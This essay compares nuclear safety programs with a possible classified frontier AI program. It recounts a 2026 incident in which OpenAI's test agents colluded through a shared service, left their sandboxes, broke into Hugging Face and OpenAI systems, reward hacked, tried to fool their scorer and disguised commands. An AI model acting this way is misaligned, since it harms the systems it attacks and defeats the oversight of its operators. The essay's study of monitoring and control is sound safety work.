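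NASA first followed the board's design fairly closely. By early 2005, its chief engineer held the technical authority and delegated it to specialists called warrant holders, a term NASA borrowed from the Navy. Michael Griffin, who became administrator that April, soon replaced the system. He gave the authority to the engineering departments at NASA's field centers, with separate lines of authority for safety and for crew health. Engineers still worked alongside each program, but they reported to their center's engineering management instead of the program manager, and the program no longer controlled their pay. This put the authority where most of the engineers were, but also under center directors, who had their own reasons to want the programs to succeed.

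The 2006 launch of the shuttle Discovery tested the new arrangement. Foam had come off the tank again during the first flight after Columbia, and both the chief engineer and the head of safety recommended against launching until NASA had fixed another part of the insulation. Griffin overruled them. He reasoned that the crew could shelter in the space station if the shuttle was damaged, which is also why the two men didn't appeal. Discovery launched on July 4 and returned safely. The objections had reached the head of the agency, which hadn't happened in 1986 or 2003, but the person who had to keep the program going still had the final say.

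NASA flew the shuttle 22 times after Columbia without losing a crew. Defense Daily's *Shuttle Columbia inquiry offers sobering grist for aviation safety at large* counts two fatal accidents in the first 113 flights. At that rate, the chance of 22 safe flights in a row would be (111/113)^22, or about 68 percent, so the later record is almost no evidence that the reorganization worked. Showing an improvement at the 95 percent confidence level would have taken nearly 170 safe flights, more than the 135 the shuttle made in all.

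Reorganization also couldn't change the shuttle's basic design. The board said the shuttle was "not inherently unsafe," but the Los Angeles Times' *Shuttle Report Misses Mark on Safety, Experts Contend* (2003) quotes a retired NASA rocket engine expert who believed it was inherently unsafe. If he was right, a stronger technical authority might have had to ground it permanently.

### The weapons plants under Watkins

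Of these cases, the nuclear weapons plants most closely resemble a secret program in need of reform. Contractors had run them for the government since the 1940s and 1950s, largely exempt from outside regulation. When Admiral James Watkins became energy secretary in March 1989, the plants had decades of contamination and some badly aged equipment. Watkins was a nuclear submariner who had worked for Rickover and later served as chief of naval operations.

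Three months after James Watkins became Energy Secretary, FBI agents searched one of his department's plants for evidence of environmental crimes. The plant, Rocky Flats in Colorado, made plutonium parts for bombs. The Energy Department had been paying performance bonuses to Rockwell, the contractor that ran it. Rockwell later pleaded guilty and paid an $18.5 million fine.

Watkins brought in people from the nuclear Navy and set up an internal nuclear safety office that reported to him. He sent inspection groups called Tiger Teams, which had carried out 35 assessments by 1992, to the department's sites. He also made safety and environmental performance count for at least 51 percent of contractors' bonuses. The department also became less secretive. In 1990, Watkins acknowledged that radioactive releases from the Hanford plant in Washington State in the 1940s had been large enough to threaten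 the health of people living nearby.

He was willing to stop work. Rocky Flats suspended plutonium production in late 1989, and inspectors found about 62 pounds of plutonium in its ventilation ducts, enough for several bombs. At Savannah River in South Carolina, three reactors that made weapons material had shut down before he arrived. He spent heavily to restart one of them, K Reactor. In December 1991, it leaked radioactive water into the Savannah River during tests. It ran briefly in 1992 and never operated again.

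Giving the plants the Navy's working habits was much harder. Naval Reactors had trained its headquarters staff for decades to judge what contractors told them, while Watkins inherited a department that relied on its contractors for much of its technical knowledge. The sites also did very different work, from machining plutonium to running reactors, so lessons from one were often of little use at another. The Tiger Teams produced thousands of findings, and scientists at the national laboratories complained that trivial violations got much the same attention as serious hazards.

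*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar danger in other industries, where people treat risk-management routines as ends in themselves and lose sight of the risk. Some of that probably happened here, but a department that had missed 62 pounds of plutonium in its ducts also needed a thorough search.

Watkins left in January 1993, after less than four years. The Cold War had ended, and the government no longer needed most of what the plants produced. Rocky Flats became a cleanup project, and the factory no longer exists. Watkins exposed dangerous conditions and kept some of the worst facilities from running, which was an achievement. But nobody can tell whether his reforms would have made the plants safe to operate, because most of the important plants never went back to full production.

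### Why some copies worked better

SUBSAFE and INPO have the best results of the four. NASA's technical authority improved the handling of dissent, but there were few chances to test it on the shuttle. Watkins's main achievement was stopping dangerous work.

| Copy | Who paid the safety staff | Who could stop work | Time under the new system |
|---|---|---|---|
| SUBSAFE | Navy headquarters | Program manager, technical authority or safety office | Since 1963 |
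| INPO | The companies jointly | The regulator, not INPO | Since 1979 |
| NASA's shuttle | The program until Columbia, then NASA separately | The administrator, after hearing objections | 2005 to 2011 |
| Weapons plants | The Energy Department and its contractors | The energy secretary | Less than four years |

Safety staff could speak more freely when the program they were checking didn't pay them, as NASA learned from Columbia. The people running hazardous operations also needed a financial reason to listen, which INPO's members got from their insurer. Watkins's bonus rule gave the weapons contractors a similar reason, but it came after decades in which production had mattered more than safety.

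Somebody also had to be able to stop work. INPO shows that the inspectors don't need this power themselves if a regulator has it and will use it. Watkins had more formal power over the weapons plants than INPO ever had over a power station, but stopping a plant doesn't train its staff or repair its equipment.

The stronger copies of the model made people pay attention to accidents elsewhere. According to NASA, the Navy's Portsmouth shipyard had 24 hours to report a problem that could affect other yards, and followed with a full report on causes and remedies within ten days. Workers could be punished for hiding a mistake, but not for making an honest one. NASA's own database of lessons, by contrast, was voluntary, and few engineers used it regularly.

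People also took an accident elsewhere more seriously when it could hurt them. A meltdown at one commercial plant could close the rest, and a submarine's senior managers and designers routinely go aboard for its sea trials. By contrast, few shuttle managers flew on the shuttle, and an accident at one weapons plant did little direct harm to the contractor at another.

Time may be the hardest of these conditions to copy. The Navy changed SUBSAFE's original requirements 37 times in 11 years before it put them into a permanent manual. Commercial plants took two decades to reach their present performance. Even an established program has to keep replacing its experts. Sullivan told Congress that the Navy's ship command had hired more than 1,000 engineers since 1998 but had gained only 300 after departures, and he worried whether it could keep supervising submarine work properly. But safety programs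 last partly because they work, since governments and companies tend to abandon ones that don't.

Differences in technology might explain the results as much as differences in organization. SUBSAFE and INPO dealt with submarines and reactors that engineers already understood fairly well and that ran for thousands of hours a year. The shuttle was still an experimental vehicle that flew a few times a year, and many of the weapons plants were old and unlike one another. Four cases are too few to tell whether the Navy's methods would have done as well on these harder technologies, even with the money, power and time.

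## Where frontier AI differs from a naval reactor

Rickover's methods worked for naval reactors, whose failures engineers could define, measure and test for on land. If engineers can't do the same for frontier AI, an organization that copied his methods faithfully could still fail.

Researchers have argued for years about how far nuclear history applies to AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that try to draw lessons from it. Most deal with the early atomic era, strategy between rival powers, or treaties and international agencies. A newer group covers domestic safety rules, with examples from civilian nuclear power, aviation, medicine and finance. Naval Reactors fits best with these examples, except that it wrote its own safety rules and kept its designs secret.

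Critics of these comparisons point out that AI is software, changes very quickly, comes mostly from private companies and is hard to monitor. They also note that governments don't agree on its dangers as they did on the bomb's after Hiroshima. Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even when the technologies differ, because it helps to know that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI. That is a good reason to study the Navy's reactors, but their example would justify a classified AI program only if the conditions behind the Navy's record also existed in AI or someone created them.

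### Failures that people can count

Engineers can define core damage before they build a reactor, and instruments can detect it. There were also proposed numerical limits on the risk from nuclear power. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) describes one from Chauncey Starr, a Manhattan Project engineer who helped invent modern risk analysis. He suggested a maximum of about 100 deaths a year per million people, with a much lower target. Starr thought engineers should estimate the risk and a democratic government should decide how much to accept.

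Nobody has agreed on a limit like this for AI. Khlaaf and Myers West complain that companies' safety frameworks contain claims such as a model not causing "large-scale catastrophe," without giving a number or defining catastrophe. In established safety engineering, the strictest standard rating allows a protective system to fail at most once in every 10,000 times it is needed.

They think national security work makes the problem worse, because talk of an arms race with China gives developers and the military a reason to accept risks that ordinary safety engineering would rule out, and because military classification on top of corporate secrecy leaves few people able to object. The Soviet submarine fleet fits that warning well, but the American fleet doesn't, because Naval Reactors was also racing a rival and still limited its workers' radiation doses decades before civilian plants had to.

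Khlaaf and Myers West also dismiss as speculative the worry that AI models might cause harm by acting on their own. Events in 2026 have made that position much harder to defend, but their complaint about the missing numbers is still valid.

Some AI failures are easy enough to define. An article in the National Law Review suggests that regulators name conduct that must not occur, such as an AI system escaping its permitted environment, entering other systems without authorization or misleading its overseers. A program could count most of these, as the Navy counts radioactive releases and radiation doses. It would have more trouble detecting a model that gives slightly worse advice whenever honest advice would get it retrained. A classified program could therefore define and count a useful set of failures, but would probably miss some of the worst.

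### Who noticed in July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. (An agent is a model that carries out a task by itself, for example by writing and running programs.) This is the best evidence so far on who detects an accident at an AI developer.

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit security flaws. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer that was supposed to have no internet access. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the 898 tasks included 198 that none of its models had solved, some of which may be impossible. Agents stuck on these tasks began leaving messages for each other in a software service that all the sandboxes shared. They found a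 way through this service to the internet, and then into Hugging Face.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies how to control them. They think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. The agents were worried about a check on their methods that OpenAI apparently hadn't included.

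OpenAI's account gives this sequence:

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | Who noticed at the time |
|---|---|---|
| May 12–26 | Left messages for each other during training and reached the internet | An OpenAI team, in late May |
| June 26–27 | Took over the shared service and probed the network | OpenAI's on-call staff, who decided the test could continue |
| July 4–5 | Overloaded the shared service until it failed | OpenAI's security staff, who repaired it and let testing resume on July 7 |
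| July 8–10 | Rebuilt their message board and reached the internet again | Nobody, as far as OpenAI reports |
| July 11–13 | Broke into Hugging Face and ran programs on 41 of its servers | Hugging Face |
| July 19 | Took control of part of OpenAI's own cloud systems | OpenAI's security monitoring |

OpenAI's staff saw the behavior first, about six weeks before the attack. But OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the leaders handling the July 5 repair didn't know that the message board existed or why it mattered. They fixed the security hole without knowing that the agents had been working together.

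Hugging Face was the first to recognize the attack itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, reported that the company had detected an intrusion by an autonomous AI system, largely by using its own AI tools. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its own data.

The National Law Review article says OpenAI detected nothing until one of the targets began tracking the attack. That order of events is about right, but the agents' attack on OpenAI's own systems triggered its alarm on July 19, independently of Hugging Face's announcement. The next day, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face passwords and keys among the agents' files. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and had found an OpenAI address in its own investigation. OpenAI might well have traced the attack alone, though more slowly and with less certainty.

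### Whether a classified program would have noticed

In 1968 a Japanese boat could measure radioactivity beside an American submarine without the Navy's help, because radiation from a leak reaches any detector close enough. An AI model gives off nothing comparable. Outsiders can estimate a data center's size from its buildings and power supply, but they can't tell whether a model inside is cheating on its tests. Some of the researchers Hatz reviews want to verify AI treaties by keeping track of advanced chips, as inspectors do with uranium. That might show how much computing power a country has, but not what the models are doing.

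AI agents can also interfere with the evidence. Wijk and colleagues found that the agent had disguised at least one command in about 7 percent of the transcripts they checked. The disguises were all small in scale, and OpenAI reports that the tampering it observed didn't affect the logs its monitors rely on, but an investigator still needs to worry about tampering. By contrast, when sailors on USS Hampton invented their water chemistry results, an inspector could still have tested the water.

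There are good reasons to think a classified program would have caught the July attack. OpenAI's own monitoring eventually caught the agents, and a government program would probably have more security staff. The victim of an intrusion can also notice it, even if the attacker is secret.

But the victim might never learn who was responsible. Hugging Face found an OpenAI address, but a secret program would try hard not to leave one. If the program realized its own agents were responsible, it would have to choose between warning the victim and protecting its secrecy. Meanwhile, the victim might blame a foreign government. In 1968, Naval Reactors' investigators cleared their own submarine without ever explaining the reading, and a secret AI program would be at least as tempted to do the same.

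Classification would also make it harder for warnings to reach the right people. Word of the late-May sighting failed to reach them even in a company with no formal rule against sharing it between teams. In a classified program, people normally see only what they need for their own work, so the leaders repairing a server might not have clearance for the training run where the trouble began. In a study of early nuclear policy that Hatz reviews, Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that secrecy can badly damage an organization's ability to think a decision through.

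Publicity must also have helped by making such events harder to ignore. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) notes that in the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta both said their models had also hacked real systems during testing, though it isn't clear that OpenAI's disclosure prompted theirs.

Outside investigators had only limited access even at an unclassified company. For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, which set the dates they could cover and could remove any non-public information from their report. They could not examine the earlier events in training or the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. They had so much material that they delegated much of the reading to AI agents they describe as often unreliable. They write that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing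 important to their conclusions. In a comment on LessWrong's copy of the report, one reader called the terms extremely restrictive and wanted access like that of federal crash investigators, by law if necessary.

METR also wants more access. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what a thorough inquiry would need, including complete transcripts, staff interviews, and the ability to run the models and search their training data.

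In 1990, Congress's auditors had much more freedom at the laboratories of the Navy's classified reactor program than METR had at an unclassified AI company. OpenAI did let investigators in within ten days of discovering its role, while events were still fresh. A program can be secret from the public and still open to inspectors, as long as someone with power over it insists on letting them in.

Better monitoring could also help. OpenAI now uses AI systems to read its models' written reasoning and warn staff about suspicious behavior. It expects staff to pause the work if they can't show within 30 minutes that a serious warning is false. OpenAI believes this system would have warned staff more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in. That is plausible, but people who have just studied a failure are likely to be better at catching similar failures than different ones.

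The 30-minute rule also depends on having few false alarms. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July tests. If a monitor wrongly flagged one harmless run in a hundred, 30,000 runs would produce 300 false alarms. *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (Dietterich, 2018) gives an example from South Wales, where police face-recognition cameras correctly identified 234 wanted people and raised 2,451 false alarms. Staff who see that many false alarms will be tempted to dismiss the next alarm without checking it.

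For now, outsiders can't independently detect most AI failures. A classified program could partly make up for this with security-cleared inspectors and monitoring systems that the program's managers can't switch off. It would still lack the chance of an outsider with the right instrument noticing something the inspectors missed.

### How settled the science is

By the time Nautilus sailed, physicists could calculate quite accurately how a chain reaction would behave and how much heat a reactor would give off after a shutdown. Rickover's engineers knew much less about materials, but they could test them and record the results in a handbook. AI developers have no such handbook. They train a model by adjusting billions of numbers until it does well on a huge range of tasks, and nobody can reliably predict from those numbers how it will behave in a new situation.

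OpenAI's explanation of the July attack shows how far the science has to go. One cause the company identifies is reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in a way its developers didn't intend. In one training task, OpenAI asked an agent to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a reward, which made similar behavior more likely. In reviews after the attack, OpenAI found that such break-ins had become more common during one of the model's training runs.

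OpenAI also believes the message boards grew out of training in which it had allowed agents to work together. That may be right, and METR has proposed testing it by removing parts of the training data, retraining the model and seeing whether the behavior changes. Investigators of the SL-1 accident could calculate why lifting one control rod destroyed the reactor, but nobody can yet do the equivalent calculation for a model.

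Technical authority is worth less without the knowledge to tell whether a fix works. The director of an AI program could refuse to release a model, just as Rickover could refuse a pipe. But Rickover could also specify seamless pipe and know that it would hold, while the director might order a fix and have no way to tell whether it had removed the fault or only hidden it. AI programs lack this knowledge, and a government can fund the research to gain it but can't decide when that research will succeed. Classification would probably slow the research, because fewer people could work on it.

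### How long a design lasts

The Navy used the S5W plant in many submarines. The plant in the Los Angeles class, which entered service in 1976, is still at sea, so crews and inspectors have had decades to learn its faults.

The model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face lasted less than three months. OpenAI trained it in May and June, was testing it by late June, and stopped all work with it on July 25. A naval officer trains for about a year before joining a first ship, and the classroom stage alone is longer than the whole period in which OpenAI trained and tested this model.

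The pace may increase, because AI now does much of the work of building AI. The National Law Review article cites one developer's report that by May 2026 AI was writing over 80 percent of the code the developer added, and that by August its model led 26 percent of its research and development tasks. These figures are the developer's own, and they measure AI's share of the work rather than the speed of progress. Still, they suggest that designs are unlikely to settle soon on their own.

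AI developers gain experience quickly because they can run thousands of copies of a model at once. Some of what they learn should carry over to the next model, because some faults do. For example, the agents that rebuilt the message board in July had gone through training while the first board existed. But AI developers can't assume that a new model will behave like the last one, the way the Navy's safety staff could with a new S5W reactor.

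A classified program could create this condition by choosing one model and keeping it for years, which would be technically easy because a stored model doesn't wear out. But the program would fall behind anyone who kept developing new models, and its founders would probably have justified the program by the need to stay ahead.

### Whether a test can match a land prototype

Any accident with the Nautilus prototype would have happened in the Idaho desert, and the prototype was so similar to the ship's plant that its test results also applied at sea. It is difficult to design a test of an AI agent that both contains accidents and produces results that apply in real use.

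The attack on Hugging Face started inside a test. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), AI companies can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments. OpenAI has since added stronger sandboxes and two separate layers of network controls around its riskiest work.

A classified program could go further by testing models at a site with no internet connection. This is probably the comparison's strongest point in favor of secrecy. Isolation would very likely have protected Hugging Face, but not the program's own computers. OpenAI's agents gained access to 956 stored secrets in the company's internal systems, and on a classified network the nearest systems might hold military secrets. There would also be no outsider to raise the alarm, because no outsider would have been harmed.

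A well-contained test may still give the wrong result. In its July test, OpenAI had switched off safeguards that its customers' versions have. In preliminary experiments, adding back the instructions and software from one of its products cut the models' tendency to attack other systems to less than 1 percent of the earlier level. The test therefore overstated the danger of the finished product, which is acceptable in a test of the worst case. A test that understates the danger is more worrying, and this can happen because advanced models sometimes recognize a test and behave better during it. A reactor runs the same way whether or not anybody is inspecting it.

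AI tests have the great advantage of being easy to repeat. By the rule of three, 30,000 trials without a failure would support a failure rate below one in 10,000. The Navy has accumulated far fewer reactor-years than that, but OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents within days. But the calculation assumes that the trials are independent. In July, agents in supposedly separate trials communicated with each other, and about 700 went wrong together.

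With enough money and isolation, an AI program could contain its tests about as well as a prototype site contained a reactor, though prototypes weren't perfectly safe either, as the SL-1 accident showed. Making the tests resemble real use is a research problem that a bigger budget won't necessarily solve.

### Who gets hurt

A submarine's crew lives close to the reactor, so an accident could endanger them, but the people who built and tested OpenAI's agents were in no particular danger in July, and much of the damage was at another company.

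David Manheim thinks this difference makes a safety culture hard to build. People pay attention to dangers they meet often or could suffer from themselves, but most AI risks are rare or in the future, and fall mainly on other people. Safety cultures also rely on routines such as checklists and drills, which suit known dangers better than ones nobody has seen. AI researchers disagree about the main dangers, and many come from universities or start-ups, where few people had to think about the harm their work might do. Manheim recommends searching for future risks, trying to make systems fail, and using outside audits, though he expects audits to work best where people already care about safety.

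Dietterich is more optimistic about the methods of high-reliability organizations. Such organizations study every near miss, he writes, and treat a lack of failures as a sign that they aren't looking hard enough. They spread news of a problem widely instead of sending it through one reporting path. He cites an account of the US Navy adopting these practices on its Aegis cruisers, which have a highly automated defense system, after one of them shot down an Iranian airliner. He also concludes that nobody should deploy AI in a high-risk setting where the people around it can't meet this standard.

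Raemon's support is more tentative. *High Reliability Orgs, and AI Companies* describes a group of hospitals that adopted similar practices and reported that serious safety events fell to zero over nine years. Raemon found the zero hard to believe but encouraging, and thought that tracking failures and auditing current practice would probably carry over to AI companies. Letting the greatest expert decide seemed riskier to Raemon, because the person who knows most about building a model may not be good at imagining how it could go wrong.

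The July attack gives both sides some support. In May, in June and on July 5, OpenAI had the kind of near misses that Dietterich wants organizations to study. If news of them had spread as he recommends, someone might have connected them in time. AI work evidently produces frequent small failures, which weakens one part of Manheim's case. But the June responders let the test continue after they saw agents using a message board to move through the network. People who expected to be hurt by the next failure might have stopped the test sooner.

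AI staff don't bear the risk of an accident as a submarine crew does, and no reorganization will change that. A program could still make a failure hurt their pay, their careers or the program's own survival. The commercial nuclear industry did something like this after Three Mile Island, but it had a recent partial meltdown to motivate it.

### One customer or many competitors

The US Navy is the only customer for Naval Reactors' ship plants. No rival could win the Navy's business by offering a cheaper plant with thinner shielding, so Rickover could delay a submarine without losing the next order. An AI company that delays a model can lose customers to several competitors within weeks. OpenAI did pause some of its work after July, but only in response to a public attack on another company.

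This is the easiest condition for a government to create. It could put frontier development under one program, pay for it and end the race between American companies. That might make a pause much easier, since the program's director wouldn't lose sales by pausing.

Rivals abroad would remain, and secrecy may not hold them back for long. Hatz describes Toby Ord's study of how Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project. Ord concludes that even with security as tight as Los Alamos had, the key ideas would leak and competitors would stay close behind, leaving little time for safety research. Stafford and colleagues, whose work Hatz also reviews, model technology races and find closely matched competitors especially dangerous. They also find that investment in safety can sometimes increase the risk, because it encourages developers to deploy less mature systems sooner. If these studies are right,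 a single American program would have less room to slow down than Rickover did.

A single program would also have fewer outsiders around it. Hugging Face, a separate company with its own security staff, recognized the July attack and was free to publish what it found. A government that absorbed or classified most of the industry would gain control over the pace of development, but it would have to find someone else to recognize such attacks and report them publicly.

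## Writing the rules for a classified AI program

The United States government has built a secret process for testing commercial AI models, and its military runs such models on classified networks. The government doesn't appear to have announced a program to train its own frontier model in secret, but one could exist unannounced, and a June 2026 directive would allow such a program.

### US policy in late 2026

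President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on June 2, 2026. Under the order, the National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies develop classified benchmarks for the cyber abilities of AI models. The NSA's director then decides which models count as "covered frontier models." Developers can volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order expressly doesn't authorize mandatory licensing, so it gives the NSA no power to hold back a model.

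The administration finished the voluntary framework by its August deadline. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the administration wouldn't disclose the framework's contents, although only the benchmarks and thresholds are classified.

Another directive, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), comes closer to describing a classified program. Under it, national security agencies normally adapt commercial models but may develop AI internally when a commercial product doesn't suit their security or mission needs. It also calls for a classified annex and a plan to build high-security AI computing facilities. This wording would let an agency start a secret frontier program or something much smaller, such as a tool for sorting satellite images.

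Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported early military deployments of frontier models tuned for the armed forces. Tuning adjusts an existing model and takes much less work than training a new one, but outsiders probably can't examine the tuned versions.

In October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy on AI, which his administration now officially calls "super intelligence." According to Zee News, its leaders are the director of national intelligence, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the head of the federal personnel office. They report to the president and his chief of staff. Their announced duties are coordination and outreach, with no stated power to inspect a model or stop a training run. The Justice Department has since set up a task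 force to work with them. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* describes its main concerns as law enforcement and the misuse of AI, which wouldn't obviously include an accident inside a government program.

The nearest deadlines come from the voluntary accord that six companies signed at the White House in September. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists the dates the companies agreed on when they met the administration's task force on December 3. By the end of 2026, each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies will aim to have a board committee review their compliance by that date.

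These measures leave most of the rules for a classified program unwritten. Anyone drafting the rest has the Navy's example and a few published proposals to work from.

### Defining the accident

The rules should first define the accident the program exists to avoid, and NSPM-11 shows how easily a definition can leave gaps. It describes AI incident response as dealing with degraded performance or lost data in AI systems, including malfunctions and attacks on them. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 hadn't lost any data, and their performance hadn't degraded, so a lawyer could argue either way about whether that attack would count.

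A better definition of an accident would describe something investigators can check afterward, as they can check a reactor for core damage. An accident could be any event in which a model enters a system outside the program without authorization, copies itself somewhere its operators haven't approved, or keeps running after someone orders it to stop. Lesser reportable events would include entering another team's files, disguising commands, and passing messages between runs that should be separate. OpenAI's agents did some of these things weeks before the July attack.

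Some reports should be due even when nothing seems wrong. In her proposal for a centralized government project, Hastings-Woodhouse wants technical teams to report at regular intervals, whenever a model shows a listed capability, and whenever "effective compute" grows by a set multiple. (Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted for more efficient methods.) When she wrote in 2025, OpenAI's threshold for new tests was a twofold increase, Anthropic's fourfold and Google DeepMind's sixfold. Over a hundredfold increase, OpenAI's rule would trigger six rounds of tests, Anthropic's three and Google DeepMind's two. She also wants the threshold for reporting a capability to be well below the one for a pause, so that leaders hear about a danger while they still have time to act.

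A broad definition produces a large number of reports, which can hide the serious ones. The program would probably have to adjust its definitions as it learned, as the Navy did. It could keep counting under the old definition for a few years after each change, so that readers could tell a real improvement from the effect of a new way of counting.

### One director or a board

Rickover thought that shared responsibility meant nobody was responsible. Hastings-Woodhouse wants a civilian-led board of technical experts to make the biggest decisions, with binding powers that Congress would set out in law. The board would decide whether the project could train a model at a new level of computing power, and whether staff could use a finished model for particular kinds of research.

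Before each major step, the technical team would have to present a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the step is safe. These steps include starting training, first using the model inside the project and expanding its access to data or computers. A supermajority of the board would then have to approve the step. She accepts that nobody can yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than today's, and concludes that the project will probably have to pause.

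Her main template is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which has up to five members, no more than three from one party. The Energy Department must respond to the board's recommendations but can reject them, so her version would be much stronger.

To estimate what such a board could gain and lose, suppose each of its five members judges a model correctly 70 percent of the time, independently of the others, and approval takes four votes.

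| Who decides | Chance of approving an unsafe model | Chance of blocking a safe one |
|---|---|---|
| One director | 30% | 30% |
| Board, three votes of five | 16% | 16% |
| Board, four votes of five | 3% | 47% |

The supermajority rule catches nearly all the unsafe models but blocks almost half of the safe ones. That could be worthwhile when a mistake is irreversible but not for routine decisions, so she would let a simple majority decide those. The figures depend heavily on the members judging independently. If all five rely on the same briefing from the project's staff, they may do little better than one person.

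Rickover's objection still applies, because a director whose board has approved a model can blame the board if the model fails. The drafters could reduce this problem by letting the board reject a model but never order anyone to proceed with one. The director would have to sign each safety case before the board ruled on it, and would remain responsible for it. This would keep one named person in charge while adding the outside veto that Naval Reactors never had.

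The choice of members may matter more than the voting rule. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a survey of 111 AI experts, most of whom hadn't heard of basic ideas about catastrophic risk. She therefore wouldn't treat a strong record in machine learning as enough to qualify someone, and she suggests recruiting from government testing centers and independent safety groups.

### Term, removal and the second department

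A long term protects a director who delays a model that officials want. Naval Reactors' eight-year term would be very long for AI, and a director's technical knowledge could be badly out of date by the end. A six-year term with no extension would still outlast most political appointees and would prevent another career as long as Rickover's. But the program would also lose a good director on a fixed date, perhaps in the middle of a difficult decision.

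The Navy's rule that both secretaries must agree to remove the director is worth copying only if the two departments have different interests. The Pentagon would be the main customer for a classified model. The Energy Department has laboratories, large computers and long experience with secret research, and NSPM-11 already assigns it to develop AI for national security missions. It would understand the work, but it might want the model as much as the Pentagon.

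The Department of Homeland Security would bring a more useful conflict of interest, because its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency helps defend civilian networks and would probably have to help clean up after an escaped agent. However, the department has less experience training large models, and a department that doesn't understand the technology will find it hard to tell the director he is wrong. The best pairing may be the Pentagon and Homeland Security, with Energy's laboratories lending experts to Homeland Security. This would keep the experts separate from the department with the strongest reason to rush.

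The Super Intelligence Force wouldn't provide this kind of check. Its leaders come from several agencies, but they all report to the president and the chief of staff, and the director has nobody else to appeal to if the White House wants a model quickly.

### Stopping a training run

A training run is much easier to stop than a submarine's reactor. After Thresher's reactor shut down, the crew had no propulsion, but a training site that halts a run mostly loses time. Developers regularly save copies of a model during training and can usually restart from the latest one. Fifty mistaken one-hour halts a year would take up about 0.6 percent of the site's time, plus the time to redo any work since the last saved copy.

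This favors giving very junior people the power to call a halt. Under Hastings-Woodhouse's rules, any member of the technical staff could demand an immediate halt through a duty officer who had no contact with the model, in case it had learned to manipulate people. The person who called the halt might have to justify it in writing within an hour, and the board would hear about it within several more hours if the threat seemed credible. Longer halts would need increasingly senior approval.

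She acknowledges that a spy or a disgruntled employee could use false alarms to slow the project down. As an alternative, she suggests letting staff request a halt and having a safety team decide quickly. That protects the schedule better, but it assumes the team will respond and that there is time to wait for its decision. An hour's halt without permission seems a small delay to accept, especially since the duty officer would know who kept asking for them.

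Switching off a model already in military use could leave people without a tool they need in a fight. NSPM-11 tells agencies to make sure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable or materially change such a system without the government's knowledge and approval. This stops a supplier from withdrawing a model during a war, but a contractor that finds a dangerous fault might have to wait for an official to agree before fixing it. A charter for a classified program should therefore name a government officer, on duty at all hours, who can approve a fix at once.

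### Staff on site and people at the controls

Rickover's representatives were stationed with the contractors and reported to Washington, and an AI program could use the same arrangement. Hastings-Woodhouse would give the board the same access to data centers, information and personnel that the on-site contractors have. The office's representatives would also need their own copy of the monitoring records, because a contractor's summary might leave out the most important alarm. Training runs continue overnight, and staffing one desk around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or about five people, allowing for leave.

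They should work for the government office and move to another site every two or three years, before they start to see things the contractor's way. Under the September accord, each company hires the auditor who monitors its models. Even an excellent auditor will know that the company decides whether to renew the contract. NASA's safety staff were in a similar position before Columbia.

The charter should also say who may start a training run, change a monitor or dismiss an alarm. NSPM-11 orders a curriculum for national security staff who use AI, but the operators of a secret training run would need a harder test. An examiner could show them records from a past incident and ask what they would do next and why.

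The Navy's two-year limit on qualifications would be far too long for AI. An operator's qualification should probably lapse whenever the program starts training a substantially different model. Requalifying each time would be a burden in a field where skilled people are scarce and companies pay them very well. Nobody knows enough about frontier models to write an exam as thorough as the Navy's. But the program designs its own monitors, limits on each run and halt procedure, so the exam could still cover those.

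Crews also need drills. The State Department holds exercises in which staff try to deliver an urgent intelligence warning in under ten minutes, and Hastings-Woodhouse suggests using them as a model for AI emergency drills. Holding a drill at night would show whether the duty officer's phone number still works.

### Outside reviewers

A policy fellow writing in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* objects that Executive Order 14409 lets the NSA's director help set the secret benchmarks and then decide which models meet them. The NSA might delay a harmless model or miss a dangerous one. Because developers can't see the tests, they can't tell whether the agency treats every company alike, and they may decide not to take part.

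The objection applies at least as strongly to Naval Reactors, whose director also sets and enforces the safety rules. Its defenders could reply that the people who know a reactor best should judge it. That defense is weaker for an AI program, because nobody knows a new AI model as well as those people know a reactor.

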